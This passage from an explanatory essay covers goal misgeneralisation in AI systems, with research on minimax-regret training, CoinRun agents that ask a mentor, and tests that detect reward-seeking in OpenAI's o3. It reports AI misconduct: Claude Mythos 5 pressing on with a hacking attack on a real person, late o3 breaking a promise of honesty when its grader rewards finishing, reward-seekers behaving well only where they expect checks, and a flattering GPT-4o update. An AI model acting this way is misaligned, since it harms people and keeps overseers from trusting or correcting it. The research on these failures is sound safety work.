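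Feuerriegel (2026) studied the difficulty of such updating in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, using five years of Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations. The machines produce so much data that keeping all of it and repeatedly retraining on it is often infeasible. But a model that learns only from the newest configuration may forget older ones that are still in production.

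In-context adaptation leaves the weights fixed, so it doesn't have to wait for a new version. Its biological counterpart is *phenotypic plasticity*, an organism's ability to respond to its surroundings without genetic change. Kopp and Matuszewski explain that plasticity reduces the speed of change that selection has to match. If a policy can absorb a fraction *b* of each change in this way, the gap becomes

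$$L=\frac{(1-b)\,vT}{\alpha}$$

With *b* = 0.8, the gap of 20 in the first example shrinks to 4.

This works only if the system's observations reveal the change and the system has learned how to respond. A drone that had practised switching cues after a hard landing might start following damp air within a day. The agent that followed an anti-expert could observe its penalties, but it had never learned to abandon a bad guide.

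The response also has to serve the intended goal. If the drone uses recent observations only to get better at spotting glint at dusk or through cloud, it will land on more solar panels, because in-context adaptation has made it better at pursuing the proxy. Claude Mythos 5 likewise found ways around obstacles during its hacking exercise, but it did not stop when it was told that its target was a real person.

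Better predictions don't determine which goal the adaptation will serve. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot's *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions, adjust to surprises during planning, such as an object that weighs less than expected. This should help the robot carry out its plans in unfamiliar surroundings, whether or not its designers still want those plans carried out.

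Flexibility can also cause new errors. In models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, strong responses to unreliable cues increase the risk of extinction. Lloyd and colleagues argue that flexible traits are as vulnerable to mismatch as fixed ones if the new environment varies in a different pattern from the old one. Their example is a seven-month famine in the Netherlands during the Second World War. Food supply before birth had long predicted food supply in later life, so babies in the womb during the famine developed a metabolism suited to scarcity. They then grew up with plenty to eat and had more diet-related disease as adults. A language model that decides early in a long task what kind of situation it is in could make a similar mistake if the situation later changes.

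### Change that the system causes

A competent system can change its own environment. The shield-collecting agent did this when it destroyed all the monsters, and the tree-chopping agent did it when it became good enough to clear the forest. In the mite experiment, the plants didn't change, but the mites' ability to live on tomato improved relative to their ability to live on cucumber, so their preference became a bad guide to where they would do best. Gaining new abilities could likewise make an AI system's goals harmful, even if everything around it stays the same.

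If competence also speeds up change in the outside world, the gap no longer settles. Suppose the speed of change grows by a factor *r* from one update to the next. After the early updates, the gap just before update *n* is close to

$$L_n=\frac{r}{r-1+\alpha}\,v_nT$$

where *v<sub>n</sub>* is the speed of change just before that update. When *r* = 1, this is the original formula. When *r* is greater than 1, the gap grows as fast as *v<sub>n</sub>* does. If the speed increases by 20% each time, the gap is about six times as large after ten more updates. To keep it constant, the operators would have to shorten each interval by about a sixth compared with the last.

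The 20% figure is invented, and greater competence does not always have this effect. A lander that gets better at landing, for example, hardly changes the landscape. The danger is greater for a system that develops new technology, runs a large part of a market or does AI research, because its successes change the conditions that it and other systems face next.

Many systems can also change conditions for one another. In the hawk-dove game, suppose the resource's value rises from 1 to 1.5. If the animals keep playing hawk half the time, they average a payoff of 0.5. If they all adjust to the new value, they play hawk three-quarters of the time, fight much more and average only 0.1875. No animal could do better by changing its own behaviour, so in that sense none of them lags behind the change. Thousands of competing copies of an AI model could end up in the same position if each adapts quickly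 and correctly to its own situation.

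## Whether varied training or faster updating prevents the failure

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it. Varied training can therefore work if it includes enough cases that separate the proxy from the intended goal. But developers often won't know which cases those are, and some may be too rare to change what the policy learns.

### Training where the policy does worst

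*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare cases have so little effect. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but five. If the mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, a mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.995, and the best possible average is 1. Training rarely finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce a mouse that always runs to the corner.

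Their remedy is to train on levels where the policy has high *regret*, the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in a level and what this policy earns there. For a policy π in a level θ, with *V* standing for expected reward, the regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

A second program, the adversary, searches for the levels with the most regret, and the policy trains on those. For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only the five unusual mazes. The mouse's average regret would rise from 0.005 to 1, and it would have to learn to follow the cheese. The designers don't need to know beforehand that the corner is a proxy.

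An adversary that chose mazes for low scores would work less well than one that chooses them for high regret. It could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese, and a mouse learns nothing from training on those because every mouse scores 0. Regret in these mazes is also 0, because even the best possible mouse can't reach the cheese, so an adversary that chooses mazes for high regret avoids them.

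Suppose total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels separate the proxy from the intended goal, and training may stop within ε of its target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. They also prove that if training instead minimises the worst regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in any level to within ε, the policy earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. The second result holds because the policy's input identifies the level, so some policy is best in every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of them.

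The researchers tested the idea in three small grid worlds. Two were mazes, with the cheese usually in a corner in one and on a dish in the other, and the third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner maze and the keys game, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when the share was 1%.

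The best method succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Its adversary could store high-regret levels, replay them and make small random changes to them. It could also use the best possible score in each level, which the researchers had written a program to calculate.

Developers seldom have such a program. A more practical adversary estimates the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent has achieved there. In the keys game, this estimate made the same method worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so its record stays low and its estimated regret is low even when it plays poorly. The adversary then overlooks the levels the agent most needs to practise.

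The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can produce. In the main tests, the adversary could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one, so it could not produce any separating levels if training contained none. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, the method could prevent the failure even if training started with no separating levels. A simulator that can move the cheese can therefore prepare a mouse to find it in new places. The AI scheduler that kept booking restaurants during the pandemic would have needed a simulator that could produce a pandemic, and a reward function that scored restaurant bookings correctly during one.

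Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels, though they acknowledge it may be wrong in exactly those cases. They expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because those systems should also be better at finding or inventing rare situations. That seems plausible for situations that people can simulate and score, but the approach doesn't help if the designers don't yet know what they would want in the new situation.

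### Keeping two goals open

A system could also keep track of several goals that fit its training and wait for more information. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game CoinRun. Their agent first trained with the coin always at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each.

An algorithm called ACE compared these records with rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose the correct function by looking at a picture that scored highly on each. The agent then trained for 100,000 more steps, using the chosen function in place of real rewards, which was a small addition compared with the standard agent's 200 million training steps.

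| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE solves the CoinRun challenge, but their best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It may have missed some through lack of skill, since hitting a monster ends the level. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it harder for other researchers to test how well it would separate goals elsewhere.

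Averaging the two goals works fairly well in CoinRun because the coin is often on the way to the right. It would not help the lunar lander, which can't land both in a red crater and on a blue pad. Asking a person works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and the pictures show how they differ. ACE also needs observations from the changed environment before it can suggest the candidates, so it can shorten the time to a correction but can't prevent serious harm that a system does in its first encounter with the change.

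### Asking a mentor

A system might avoid that harm if it noticed that its situation was unfamiliar and asked for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a standard CoinRun agent. Its mentor was another agent, which had trained with coins in random places. Whenever the standard agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

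At each step, the agent's network gives every possible move a probability. The researchers made the agent ask a mentor for help when these probabilities showed unusual uncertainty compared with training, for example when even the most likely move had a low probability. They tested five measures of this uncertainty on 1,000 levels, and all five helped the agent get more coins. But the agent mostly asked at the wall on the far right, after passing the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than all five measures, probably because the mentor could then step in earlier.

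These measures detect uncertainty about which move to make. An agent that has learned to go right has little uncertainty when it passes a coin, because going right still works. It becomes uncertain only at the wall, where going right no longer has its usual result. A policy that misgeneralises its goal is still competent, so it may be confident throughout the period when help would be most useful.

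Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags scenes unlike those in training. It did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the game's images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal representation of each scene, it did about as well as asking at random, but they found no connection between its requests and the appearance of a coin.

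To test whether better timing was possible, they trained two more programs on the changed levels to decide when to call the mentor. Training on those levels would be unrealistic in practice, but both programs did far better than the other methods. One received the pictures and called the mentor 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation and called the mentor 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% of the time without one.

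Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. During training, the coin's position added no information beyond the wall's, so the network had little incentive to represent it. This is consistent with what Langosco and colleagues found in their agent's critic, whose estimates barely changed when a coin was present. If a policy has learned to discard the feature that has changed, a detector that relies on the policy's internal state won't detect the change either.

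The program that couldn't see the coin had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Ledges had become its own proxy for coins, so it would presumably ask in the wrong places if the coins were moved.

The mentor had also trained in the new conditions beforehand, which human supervisors would not have done on the first day of a real change. And the agent could ask for help without penalty. When the world changes quickly, more situations are unfamiliar and the supervisors have more to learn, so they could soon run out of time to help. A language model may recognise many more changes than a CoinRun agent can, but recognising a problem doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. Claude Mythos 5 could often say that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway.

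### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

A suitable training level can separate proxies such as corners and dishes from the intended goal, but no correctly scored level can separate reward from it. Researchers call a policy *reward-seeking* if it works out what its grader, the process that scores its output, will reward, and then does that. In every correctly scored level, such a policy gets the same reward as one that pursues the intended goal. It therefore has no regret, and an adversary that looks for regret finds nothing to correct. The lunar lander isn't a reward-seeker, because it earned its reward without representing the grader.

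More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. In December 2026, Apollo Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, who verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

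More varied training could favour a habit of working out what the grader rewards over heuristics that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer splits 100,000 training episodes evenly across environments. With ten environments, a heuristic that works in only one of them gets 10,000 episodes of practice, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 100. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every episode, so that habit gets 100,000 in both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context because more situations reinforce it.

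The same count, however, applies to a habit of working out what the user wants. Variety should therefore weaken narrow proxies, but it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. Grader mistakes do, because the reward-seeker scores higher whenever the grader rewards something the designers didn't want. A developer who adds hundreds of environments also has to write hundreds of graders, and some will probably contain mistakes.

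In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) detected reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring how much its behaviour changed to match. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in a prompt would be unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. The documents described what the grader rewarded but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

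Early attempts failed for an instructive reason. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that European law required a certain style of code, it concluded that the leadership would want that style too. So they put the authorities in conflict. One copy of a model learned that the grader preferred a feature *f*, such as double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy produces *f* at a rate *p* and the second at a rate *q*, the measure is

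$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The logarithms keep rates near 0% or 100% comparable with the rest. A positive result means the model's behaviour favours the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to satisfy a different authority, and the method identified the right authority for all three on short Python tasks.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

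One test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it didn't. A developer who tested it only when it held the first belief would have seen an improvement. The late version had also broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted.

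The model became more sensitive to its grader as training went on. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not vary the number of environments, so their results don't show whether variety was the cause. The effect also differed between tests, and it may not appear in every model. For a course project, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reward-seeking may depend on a model's ability, the length of its training or the faults in its graders.

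Varied training can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved a model's results on dozens of tests of good behaviour. The improvement extended beyond the subjects it had trained on and persisted under adversarial pressure. However, a model that was seeking reward could earn the same scores if it recognised the tests. Giving the model opposing beliefs about its grader would help to show whether it had learned the traits or was seeking reward.

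A reward-seeker might cope well with some rapid changes. If its graders announced new standards, it could follow them without waiting for an update. But if it believes that nobody is grading it, or if its graders can't judge the new situation, its behaviour has no fixed connection to what the designers want.

### The costs of updating faster

More frequent updates shrink the gap in the lag formula only if they move the policy in the right direction, so someone has to notice that the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. If the scheduler's operators counted only the bookings it made, they could retrain it every night without discovering that it was sending people to restaurants during a pandemic.

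Reward-seeking makes the error harder to detect, because the model behaves well wherever it expects to be checked. It may also make corrections less effective. Højmark and colleagues warn that retraining such a model may teach it only what graders reward in the corrected setting, while it continues to seek reward everywhere else.

Even a correct update may leave earlier values in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents kept valuing features that their latest training never rewarded. Developers would therefore have to test for the old values as well as the new ones.

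Frequent updates can also teach a policy new proxies, because each update uses a smaller and less varied set of recent cases. Suppose one landing in 1,000 separates a proxy from the intended goal, and a fleet of landers makes 100 landings a day. A month's data will contain about three such landings. A single day's data has less than a 10% chance of containing any, so most daily updates will include no evidence that separates the proxy from the goal. Operators can store the rare cases and replay them, much as the regret-seeking adversary does, but they first have to recognise them.

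Small batches are also more vulnerable to chance. Suppose the best thruster setting drifts by *v* at each step, and measurements of it have a random error with standard deviation σ. Every *T* steps, an update sets the thruster to the average of the measurements since the last update. The average squared error is then approximately

$$\frac{13}{12}v^2T^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Drift causes the part of the error that grows with *T*, and chance causes the part that shrinks. With *v* = 0.1 and σ = 5, updating every 10 steps instead of every 20 reduces the error from 5.6 to 3.6, but updating every 5 steps raises it to 5.3. Operators can avoid some of this increase by also averaging over older measurements, but that adds lag.

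An update can also introduce a new failure. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the new version flattered users too much. Developers can test for such problems before release, but the world keeps changing while they do. If they retrain a model every day and test each version for two weeks, the model in use will be up to 15 days out of date.
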